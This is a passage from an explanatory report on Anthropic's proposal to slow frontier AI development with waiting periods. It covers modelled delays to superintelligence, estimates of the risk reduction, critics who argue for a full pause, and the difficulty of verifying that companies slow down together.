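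Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training, and Amodei proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such rules using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The gain is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

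The delay also allows more safety work, which could reduce risk by more than the postponement itself. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, postponing the danger by a full six weeks avoids only about a hundredth of a percentage point of risk. If the extra six weeks of safety work permanently cut the yearly risk to 0.09%, the total risk over a century would fall from 9.5% to 8.6%. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the work will achieve anything like that.

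Critics wanted much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, the driver should stop, but Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

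Any joint slowdown would also need a way to detect companies that cheat. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that the leading companies would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. After Anthropic's earlier changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic could delay its own training without anyone's agreement, but its rivals did not have to slow down with it.
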